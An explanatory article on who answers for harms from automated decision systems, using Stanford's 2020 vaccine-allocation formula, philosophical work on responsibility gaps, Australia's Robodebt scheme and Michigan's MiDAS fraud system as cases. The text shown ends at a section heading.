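# Automated decisions about benefits, care and harm, and who answers for them

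## What it means to answer for a decision, and how a system can get in the way

An automated decision system is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that turns facts about a person into a result that an organisation acts on. The result may be a stopped payment, a refused operation or a lower place in a queue. Some systems are short lists of written rules, and others are statistical models fitted to past records. Governments, insurers, hospitals and armies use both kinds to decide who receives money, treatment or organs, and whom to investigate or attack.

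Automated decisions can go wrong, as decisions did when officials made them with pen and paper. But automation makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone or something else. The official can blame the program, the supplier can blame the official's instructions, and the manager can blame the member of staff who clicked "approve". Philosophers, lawyers and political theorists have argued since at least 1980 about who ought to answer when many people share in a decision, and some of them think nobody can answer for decisions made with certain machines. Many of the issues they debate arose in a small episode at a Californian hospital, where the calculation involved only addition.

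### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had about 5,000 first doses of Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine and a workforce that Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* puts at more than 35,000. It ranked its staff by score and started at the top of the list. About 1,300 of the staff were residents, doctors who train on the wards for several years after medical school. Seven of them were among the first 5,000. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that the people ahead of them included senior doctors who, by one resident's account, had been video-calling the residents from home. That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive-care shifts.

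The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, gives the outline of the formula. It had three parts and a maximum of 3.48:

score = points for age + points for job + points under California's guidelines

A higher score meant an earlier dose. Age points favoured people aged 65 and over and, oddly, those aged 25 and under. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), job points came from three measurements: how common covid-19 was in a person's role and department, the share of tests in that group that came back positive, and the share of all Stanford's tests that came from that role. The scoring system was a rules-based algorithm, meaning a fixed set of written rules or weights that turns answers into a result. People had chosen every rule, and the system did not learn from data.

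Residents did poorly on both of the first two parts. Most are in their late twenties or early thirties, too old for one age bonus and decades too young for the other. They also rotate between units, so their records listed no fixed location and they got no priority for working in a hard-hit one, as a chief resident explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020).

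Stanford's formula had a defensible aim. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, point out that a hospital has to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and that Stanford seems to have chosen to prevent deaths, which favours older people. But the formula looks doubtful even for that purpose. In Insight's *The Vaccine Rollout's Known Knowns and More*, the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson observed that the risk of dying is conditional, because a person must first meet the virus, then catch it, then die of it. The overall risk is the product of those chances, but Stanford added points instead. A 68-year-old who never leaves the house therefore keeps all of his age points, even though his near-zero exposure brings his overall risk close to zero.

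Robinson assumed that an emergency-room resident had about 100 times the daily exposure of a professor working from home, and that an infection was about 100 times as deadly at 70 as at 30, so the two differences cancel. The exposure figure is a guess. She thought it too generous to the professor, though good masks and ventilation would make each exposure less dangerous to the resident. On any of these assumptions, it is hard to explain seven residents in 1,300 by the aim of saving lives.

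When about a hundred doctors protested on Friday, 18 December, a manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* quotes the hospital as blaming "the complex algorithm". In Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical software and saw the formula, said that nobody should hide behind "an error in the algorithm" when they had designed the algorithm themselves. He was surely right in this case, because a formula with three parts is not complex and nobody has pointed to an error in its arithmetic.

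The episode does not show that hospitals should avoid formulas, either. Providence Health, a hospital group based in Seattle, also scored its staff of more than 200,000, but first asked each person about their role and place of work. San Jose Inside's *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them* reports a smoother process there. The medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco, instead used a panel of doctors, administrators and ethicists, and put everyone who worked in its high-risk areas, including cleaners, into one priority group.

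### The steps between an aim and a person

Any automated allocation goes through roughly the same steps, and someone makes a decision at each one. In a public agency, different people in different buildings often make these decisions.

| Step | What someone has to settle | Who usually settles it in a public agency | What happened at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | Whom the good is for, or which harm to prevent | Legislators, ministers, senior officials | State guidelines put workers at risk of direct exposure first; Stanford added age and community risk |
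| Data | Which facts count, and what to do when one is missing | Whoever keeps the records, often another agency | Residents had no location on file |
| Formula or model | How much each fact weighs | In-house analysts or a supplier | Stanford's own experts wrote the rules |
| Cut-off | The score or rank at which people start to receive the good or suffer the action | Managers, budgets, available supply | The county decided how many doses arrived |
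| Human check | Who looks before the result takes effect, and what they may change | Caseworkers, clinicians | The lists went out before leaders had finished reviewing them, by their account |
| Notice | What the person learns, and when | The department that writes the letters | A chief resident's email passed on the reasons |
| Appeal | Who can change the result afterwards | A review team, then a tribunal or court | No channel existed; doctors protested |

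According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020), Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows (doctors in further specialist training) within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders had not noticed that almost none would fall within the first 5,000. If this is correct, the same ranking would have caused far less trouble with a shipment twice the size. One body chose the weights, but the Santa Clara County health department set the size of the shipment and so, without knowing it, decided which people the weights would exclude.

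A trial run would have exposed the problem. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff a form asking for job, age and level of training and looked at the resulting list. Somebody does seem to have looked, because the chief residents wrote that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday, three days before the first injections, and decided not to change the list. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known, but told The Stanford Daily that the lists "were intended for review" and that people had taken them as final. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the leaders conceded in their letter of apology that they should have acted more swiftly.

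A check of this kind is useful only if the checker has the power of override, meaning they can replace the system's result with their own decision. If the person approving results lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, the approval is a nominal review. The Stanford case is simple because its leaders had full power of override. They were also both the system's builder and its deployer, the organisation that uses a system on people. In many public agencies, the builder is a company under contract, so the agency and the company can each blame the other.

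Mistakes in turning an aim into a rule also happen higher up, and they don't require a computer. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that the federal committee advising on vaccines adopted good principles, such as reducing health inequities, and then recommended rules that contradicted them. One of their examples is a priority for health workers so broad that it included people at little risk.

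### Causing, answering, being to blame and paying

The word "responsible" can describe at least four relations to a harm. A hypothetical case helps to tell them apart. A benefits office buys a program from a software company. The program gives every claim a risk score, here a number estimating how likely fraud is. A manager tells staff to suspend payment on any claim above 80. A clerk in another agency mistypes a woman's income, and her claim scores 83. A caseworker suspends her payments, and she loses her flat.

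The clerk's typing error, the manager's cut-off and the caseworker's click are all causes of the harm. It is easy to cause harm in this sense, and a dozen people may have done so.

Blame is harder to justify. It depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done instead. The clerk made the kind of mistake everyone makes, but the manager is blameworthy if they had read a test report in which half the flagged claims were honest and set the cut-off anyway.

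Answerability is the duty of a particular person to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects, and to correct it if it was wrong. The duty comes with the person's job, so the head of a benefits office may have behaved impeccably and still owe a woman whose payments were wrongly stopped an explanation and the missing money.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it may fall on someone who decided nothing. Under workers' compensation in the United States, for example, the employer or its insurer pays for an injury at work whether or not anyone was at fault.

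Given these distinctions, Stanford's statements look less satisfactory than they first sound. "It was no one's malicious fault," an associate dean told the protesters, according to The Washington Post's *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020). That is very likely true, but it rules out only malice, and people can also be to blame for carelessness. A spokesperson took "complete responsibility" on the institution's behalf, yet the hospital would not discuss the formula with reporters, and several members of its vaccine committee declined interviews. Stanford quickly did half of what answerability requires, giving more than 600 residents and fellows their first dose by the following Monday night. But most of the explanation came from a leaked slide and some departmental emails.

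### Many hands, and three other barriers

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. He was writing about government departments, not machines.

Thompson proposed judging officials one by one, asking what difference each made by acting or failing to act, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He did not accept "somebody else would have done it" as an excuse. Thompson also rejected two customary answers. The hierarchical answer makes the person at the top responsible for everything, including things that person could not have known about, and excuses subordinates who did know. The collective answer spreads responsibility over the whole organisation, so that either everyone is equally guilty or only "the department"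 is.

For the benefits office, this means looking for several people who are each partly to blame, perhaps the manager who set the cut-off and the director who never asked for a test. This seems the right way to assign blame, but it is slow and needs good records of who decided what, which the woman without a flat doesn't have. In the vaccine case, the chain ran from a federal formula that split doses among the states by adult population, through the state and the county, to the hospital. A resident there could hardly have reconstructed that chain in the week that mattered.

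Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where it is the first of four barriers to accountability. The second is bugs. Programmers regard faults in software as inevitable, and people come to treat them as something nobody answers for. The third is the computer as scapegoat, where staff say "the computer made a mistake" and the inquiry ends there. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies claim full property rights in their programs but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do.

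One of Nissenbaum's main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s because of software faults, poor safety design and poor reporting. Stanford faced only the first three barriers, because it owned its formula and had no supplier. Our imaginary office could easily face all four. It would face the fourth when it asked the software company for help and the company pointed to the contract. Nissenbaum wanted stricter standards of care for software and, for some of it, strict liability, meaning a duty to pay without proof of fault. She also insisted that paying is no substitute for answering, so even if the office's insurer compensated the woman, the office would still have to tell her what happened.

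### When nobody could have foreseen it

The people discussed so far could have known better. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines produce cases where nobody could have known better.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own behaviour, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
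3. So, for some of what such a machine does, no human meets the condition in step 1.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no human had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed for it. Stanford's formula clearly did not create one, since anyone with a spreadsheet could have worked out the list beforehand. But suppose the benefits office's program retrains itself every night on the latest investigations, and one week it begins to flag people who have recently moved house. Neither the supplier nor the manager chose this, and perhaps neither could have foreseen it.

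Somebody did choose to use an unpredictable program on people who need the money for rent, and that choice was fully under human control. This is a good reply to Matthias when the office was reckless, but a weaker one when the office tested the program, watched it daily and still wronged somebody. In that case the manager took a reasonable risk, and blaming her for the bad luck seems unfair. I think some of Matthias's gap remains, but it is much smaller than his argument suggests.

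Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), complained that the debate had fixed on blame and missed the rest. They count four gaps, which look like this in the benefits office:

- The culpability gap is Matthias's, more or less: a wrongful harm, and nobody whom it would be fair to blame.
- The moral accountability gap opens when the caseworker cannot explain the suspension even to herself or a colleague, and so loses the habit of giving reasons.
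- In the public accountability gap, citizens, courts and parliament cannot get an account from the agency, perhaps because the model is opaque, or perhaps because the supplier calls it a trade secret.
- The active responsibility gap comes earlier. Nobody who builds or uses the program sees it as their own job to prevent the harm.

Only some of this has to do with machine learning. Even a formula with three terms can open the third gap if it is secret, and Stanford's untested formula is a fair example of the fourth. The two philosophers propose designing the whole arrangement, including staff and institutions, so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own duty towards it.

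### The person nearest the machine

So far the danger has been that nobody takes the blame, but blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the automated system that failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology by absorbing the blame for its failure.

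She drew on accidents such as the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had only moments to work out what was happening. They responded badly, and 228 people died. Much of the public account focused on pilot error, and much less on how work was divided between the pilots and the autopilot, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control when the sensors failed.

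The caseworker takes blame that would otherwise fall on the benefits office. Her name is on the suspension, so the office can plausibly say that a human made the decision, but that is barely true if she handles two hundred flagged claims a day.

Even with more time she might not catch the mistakes, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). When a mostly reliable automated aid failed to flag an event, people using it missed the event more often than people working without an aid. They also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though they had correct instruments in front of them. An office that relies on a person to catch a system's mistakes should expect both errors. Experimenters have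 also measured whether working with a machine changes how responsible people feel.

Elish's argument still leaves the caseworker with some blame if she sees an obvious typing error and suspends the payment anyway. But it does imply that an office shouldn't make anyone responsible for a result they have no power to change. At Stanford, the blame fell on the formula rather than on a junior employee.

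### Is there a gap, and would it be so bad?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies the premise that most of these writers share. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising, demanding repair and imposing sanctions, which people have always adapted to new kinds of agent. If one practice has no proper target after a machine does harm, others will. He even says that the practices can extend to the machines themselves, which people can correct and restrain.

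On Tigard's view, the director of the benefits office may not announce that nobody is responsible, because someone can always be asked why the office adopted the program and kept it running. This is convincing, and for rules-based systems it is close to the whole truth. Tigard's extension of his view to machines helps less, since correcting a program does nothing for a claimant it has already harmed. A defender of Matthias can also object that Tigard lists other useful things to do but doesn't answer Matthias's question, which was whether anyone deserves blame for this particular harm.

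Others accept that gaps exist and see some good in them. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), considers decisions where every option wrongs somebody. Such decisions weigh heavily on the people who make them, and handing some of them to a machine may be a worthwhile relief. Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring go further in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if she never feels guilty and the choice wasn't tragic. If a machine makes the decision and a gap opens, nobody is responsible for any wrong that results. They see this as a reason to automate, especially where wrongdoing is likely, but one that other reasons may outweigh.

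Suppose that caseworkers and the program would each wrongly refuse fifty people a year. On this argument, the office should lean towards the program, because it spares the caseworkers from having wronged fifty people. But people who expect blame have a motive to check for mistakes, and if the office removes that motive, the number of wrongful refusals may rise above fifty. A director who brings in the program so that nobody will be to blame has also made a decision of her own, and she seems a strong candidate for blame for it.

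The argument is also only about blame. Even if it is right, the fifty people still need someone to tell them why they got nothing and to correct the mistake. An office can give that duty to a named official before it switches the program on, however unpredictable the program is. If the official then finds that she cannot explain the scores, she has grounds to stop using them. Stanford's doctors got their correction within days, after filling the lobby of a famous hospital in front of television cameras, an option that people on benefits seldom have.

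## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a computer program to tell several hundred thousand people that it had overpaid them benefits and wanted the money back. Many owed nothing. Officials called the program the Online Compliance Intervention, but the public called it Robodebt. Like Stanford's vaccine formula, it was a rules-based algorithm whose results anyone could have checked with a calculator. Stanford dropped its formula within days, while Robodebt ended almost five years after government lawyers first advised that its central step was unlawful.

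Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government actually collected more than A$750 million, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### How an honest report became a debt

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which adjusted their payments. The tax office separately held a figure for each person's wages over the whole year. Robodebt compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the federal body (NACC for short) that investigates corruption among officials and ministers, sets out the steps:

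1. Take the person's wages for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide them by 26 to get a figure for every fortnight. This is income averaging.
3. Compare that figure with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they do not prove it, treat the average as their real income and demand the matching part of the benefit back.

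Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job. They spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

- Wages for the year: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- Average per fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450
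- False debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

This person was entitled to all of the A$6,500 they received, and Robodebt would demand nine-tenths of it back.

Someone who earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claimed the benefit for 13 of them and reported no income really would owe A$5,850. This person and the one in the previous example have identical tax records and made identical reports, so no calculation from those figures alone can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires payslips, bank statements or a call to the employer.

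Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay all year, but people on benefits often have uneven pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the government's data for the later public inquiry, singled out students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year does not match the Australian tax year, which starts in July. A student who finishes in November and starts work in December has five months of student payments and seven months of wages in the same tax year, and averaging spreads the wages over all twelve months.

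Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated each suspicious case and usually asked both the recipient and the employer for records. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only as a last resort. Robodebt removed the officer's search and required recipients to find the evidence themselves, for years as far back as 2010–11. If they didn't provide it, the program used the average. It therefore treated a person's silence like a failed investigation, although someone who doesn't answer a letter may have moved house or may still have their payslips.

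Human officers also took shortcuts under the older process. When the department's successor sampled cases from 2003 to 2020, it found 714 income calculations that relied on apportionment, a method similar to averaging. In 457 of them, the file already held enough evidence for a proper calculation. But officers could only do this to a limited number of people. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the department could manage fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. The plan for Robodebt was about 867,000 interventions in three years, roughly ten times that rate.

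### How the legal warning disappeared

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. Officials in the compliance branch of Human Services came up with the idea in late 2014. In December, Social Services advised that raising debts this way would be unlawful unless parliament changed the legislation, which required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight.

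In February 2015, Human Services sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The brief included the warning about legislation. Morrison signed it, which authorised the two departments to develop the idea together. On 25 March a cabinet committee approved the scheme, one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. By then the cabinet paper did not mention averaging, and its checklist stated that no new legislation was needed. The forecast saving of about A$1 billion had not changed.

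Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the NACC's investigation, found that one official, Mark Withnell, had lied. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had told Human Services that it could not change how it calculated income without new legislation. The next day Withnell, the general manager in charge of compliance at Human Services, told two of Wilson's colleagues that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then removed the references to averaging from the draft and added a sentence promising no change to the way officials assessed income. He knew that averaging was still central to the scheme. Kilgour judged this to be serious corrupt conduct, though she was not satisfied that he also meant to deceive the cabinet committee.

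Kilgour found no grand motive. Withnell was exhausted, and he worked for Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary whom many witnesses described as a bully. Kilgour thought Golightly had probably told him to do something about Wilson's condition, but found no evidence that Golightly had ordered him to lie, and several credible witnesses described Golightly as honest. Golightly died before the public inquiries began and never gave her own account.

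Withnell's lie may not have made much difference, because the two departments might have persuaded themselves to adopt the scheme anyway. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the two colleagues had realised by 25 March that the scheme did involve averaging. By then they had also accepted Human Services' argument that this was only the old last-resort practice under another name. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who developed the proposal under Withnell, sincerely believed that argument. Kilgour thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme, or at least sent it to parliament first, but nobody obtained any.

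### Missed corrections in 2017 and 2018

By the end of 2016, journalists and recipients were complaining loudly about false debts. Human Services paused the program in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that covered the program's legality. His staff asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging.

Kilgour found that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, Social Services sent the advice, together with an explanation that Wilson approved on 1 March. It contained three claims that she knew to be misleading:

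- Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging after Social Services raised concerns.
- Because of that adjustment, Social Services no longer thought that new legislation was necessary.
- The 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

This was the other finding of serious corrupt conduct. On Kilgour's account, Wilson was protecting herself. She had let the scheme through in 2015 on a spoken assurance that it would not use averaging. When she learned in January 2017 that the assurance was worthless, she did nothing.

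In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the program complied with law and policy, and Robodebt resumed. The evidence suggests that Wilson was not to blame for the finding. The Ombudsman's own lawyers had correctly concluded in a draft appendix that the law did not authorise averaging, and Kilgour took this as proof that Wilson's reply had not fooled them. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, for reasons that remain unexplained.

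Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, decided a case against the department, and Human Services' lawyers noted that they had no grounds to challenge his ruling. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions striking down averaging. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. Each one settled only the case of the person who appealed, so the department could accept a loss, cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income.

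In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal objections at a conference. Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, wrote to its head that none of his criticisms were new. The following year a new head, Renee Leon, asked Musolino whether the program was lawful. Musolino assured her that it was, arguing that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. The public inquiry later concluded that the law contains no such principle.

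Meanwhile, the department kept collecting debts. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. She had already agreed to a payment plan, and the loss left her unable to pay for medical care for her sick daughter. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

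### The courts and the bill

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to act. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt, and the department recalculated it to zero before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded Amato's case. It later refunded what it had collected and cancelled what was still owed.

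Refunds did not make up for years of distress, and recipients brought a class action. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, or A$280 each if split equally among 400,000 people. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme "a shameful chapter" and thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

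Later evidence about what officials had known allowed recipients to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, the largest class-action settlement in Australian history. A scheme meant to save about A$1 billion led to A$587 million in settlements on top of the refunds. Because the money comes from taxpayers, all of this is liability without individual fault.

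### Six people and a sealed chapter

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began work in August 2022, after a change of government. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry, which took Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents. In July 2023 the commission concluded that averaging, as Human Services used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and recommended new legal rules for automated decisions. *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* (2026), by the ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, repeated her verdict on the scheme.

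Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the NACC in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first refused to investigate, saying that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). The NACC's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Kilgour began a new investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. She made findings against Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four.

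| Person | What Holmes alleged | Why Kilgour cleared them |
|---|---|---|
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | She took over the matter in late 2016, knew nothing of the 2015 assurances and pieced the history together from emails |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld proper legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | She repeated what the department's specialist lawyers had told her, and believed it |
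| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services until 2017 | Let the cabinet committee be misled; halted a request for legal advice; stopped consultants delivering a critical report | She had delegated the scheme to Golightly and did not notice the changed wording; Golightly more probably stopped the report |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Failed to ask why the legal warning had vanished | He relied on the departments' signed assurance, as ministers normally do |

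Kilgour often argued from motive. She reasoned that Campbell and Halbert had long, unblemished careers and were unlikely to have risked them on a deception that would probably come out. This argument has limited force, because Withnell also had a distinguished career and she found that he lied. The difference is that the evidence against him and Wilson was stronger and included their own admissions.

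The table also shows how people relied on each other. Campbell left the legal question to Social Services, which had accepted an assurance from Human Services. Morrison trusted both departments, and other ministers worked from a summary by the finance department. Musolino trusted her specialists. The computer played very little part in this problem of many hands.

### Should the minister have asked?

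The clearing of Morrison has drawn the most criticism. Michael Keating, a former head of the prime minister's department, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* that ministers, not their departments, sign cabinet submissions and must answer for them. He accepts that ministers may rely on experts about the law, but thinks they must still question the advice, especially after hearing conflicting opinions. His more damaging criticism is that Kilgour spent most of her effort on whether averaging needed legislation and very little on whether it made sense.

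Kilgour's reply to the charge about the law is fairly strong. Departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences before a proposal reached cabinet, so the disappearance of an objection was not in itself suspicious. If Morrison had asked about it, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood the scheme better, and he could reasonably have accepted that. Kilgour also accepted his evidence that he never asked anyone to find a way around parliament.

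Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, adds that officials conceived the scheme and that he had left the portfolio before it began. He blames the failures of his time as minister on inaccurate departmental advice. This is a good defence on legality but a poor one on accuracy, because on Holmes's reading, officials had acknowledged in the brief he signed in February 2015 that averaging was likely to get a person's actual fortnightly income wrong. A minister could have asked how this would affect people with irregular work without having any legal training.

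Kilgour and Keating can both be right, because someone can be answerable for a failure without the dishonesty that corruption requires. Kilgour wrote that a minister may be responsible to cabinet for a department's failings without any personal fault. Somebody still has to answer for those failings, however, and Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* warns that "I was not advised" has become an easy way out for ministers.

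### No charges, and no finding about averaging

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. Kilgour needed only to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that they had acted corruptly, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The most useful evidence also came from Withnell and Wilson themselves. The NACC can compel witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. Kilgour thought there was not enough evidence to convict either of them without those admissions. Compelling them to answer produced a much fuller explanation of what happened but removed the chance of punishment. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

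Withnell misled colleagues about what was in a proposal, and Wilson misled a watchdog about its history. Even a conviction for either act would not have addressed the main wrong, which was the decision to presume that hundreds of thousands of people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Ryman and Britton, who did most to develop that idea, were not among the six, and both inquiries accepted that they honestly thought it lawful. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of "serious maladministration" but pointed out that this is not the same as corruption.

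Robodebt's errors were predictable, so it did not open the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Whiteford, quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking that "they can't possibly have done that". People who overlook something so obvious when so much is at stake for others are to blame for carelessness, even if they never lied. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees officials' conduct, came closest to judging carelessness. In 2024 it found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could not discipline those who had already left, and the code does not apply to ministers.

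## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: suing the agency, its officials and its suppliers

Robodebt's victims won settlements from the Australian government. In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud by a computer system sued the state agency, the officials in charge and the companies that supplied the software. The lawsuits ran from 2015 to 2024, and each kind of defendant argued that it should not have to pay.

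Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It was a rules-based algorithm made of if-then "logic trees". In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, Judge David Lawson, who handled the main federal case, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Like Robodebt, MiDAS left people to prove their innocence, but it also labelled them as cheats and fined them.

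### How silence became fraud

Fraud under Michigan law requires an overpayment caused by an intentional falsehood or omission. MiDAS could estimate the overpayment, but its programming could not establish intent, as Lawson noted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

Some cases began when an employer objected to a claim, for example by saying that the person had resigned. Others began when MiDAS found wages and benefits in the same quarter. If the employer gave no weekly breakdown of the wages, MiDAS averaged them, as Robodebt later did, by dividing the quarter's total by 13. The agency's file on one claimant, Khadija Cole, lists her earnings as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

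MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but a "no" made no difference to the result. It also asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits. A dissenting judge in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling, set out what followed from each reply:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
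| I had not been paid yet; I reported net pay instead of gross; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported for me | Repayment, but no fraud |
| Other | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post | Fraud |

No option allowed people to say they had met the conditions for benefits. If a victim of identity theft truthfully answered that someone else had filed the claim, MiDAS would find the victim guilty.

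Most of the intentional fraud findings that federal inspectors reviewed came from unanswered questionnaires. People had good reasons not to answer. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many of the people it questioned had stopped claiming long before. It either put the form in their online account and sent an email that did not mention fraud, or mailed the form to the last address on file. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, but MiDAS kept using the same addresses. Michelle Davison told the agency in December 2014 that she now lived in a homeless shelter, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire that had gone to her old address, and it found her guilty of fraud the next month.

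Some people were easier to reach. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the federal case, admitted deleting the agency's emails, and someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

After a fraud finding against Cahoo, the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $35,475 before interest of 1% a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10 to 15%. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days could lose their tax refunds and part of their wages. The notices gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls unanswered.

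### What the 93% figure measures

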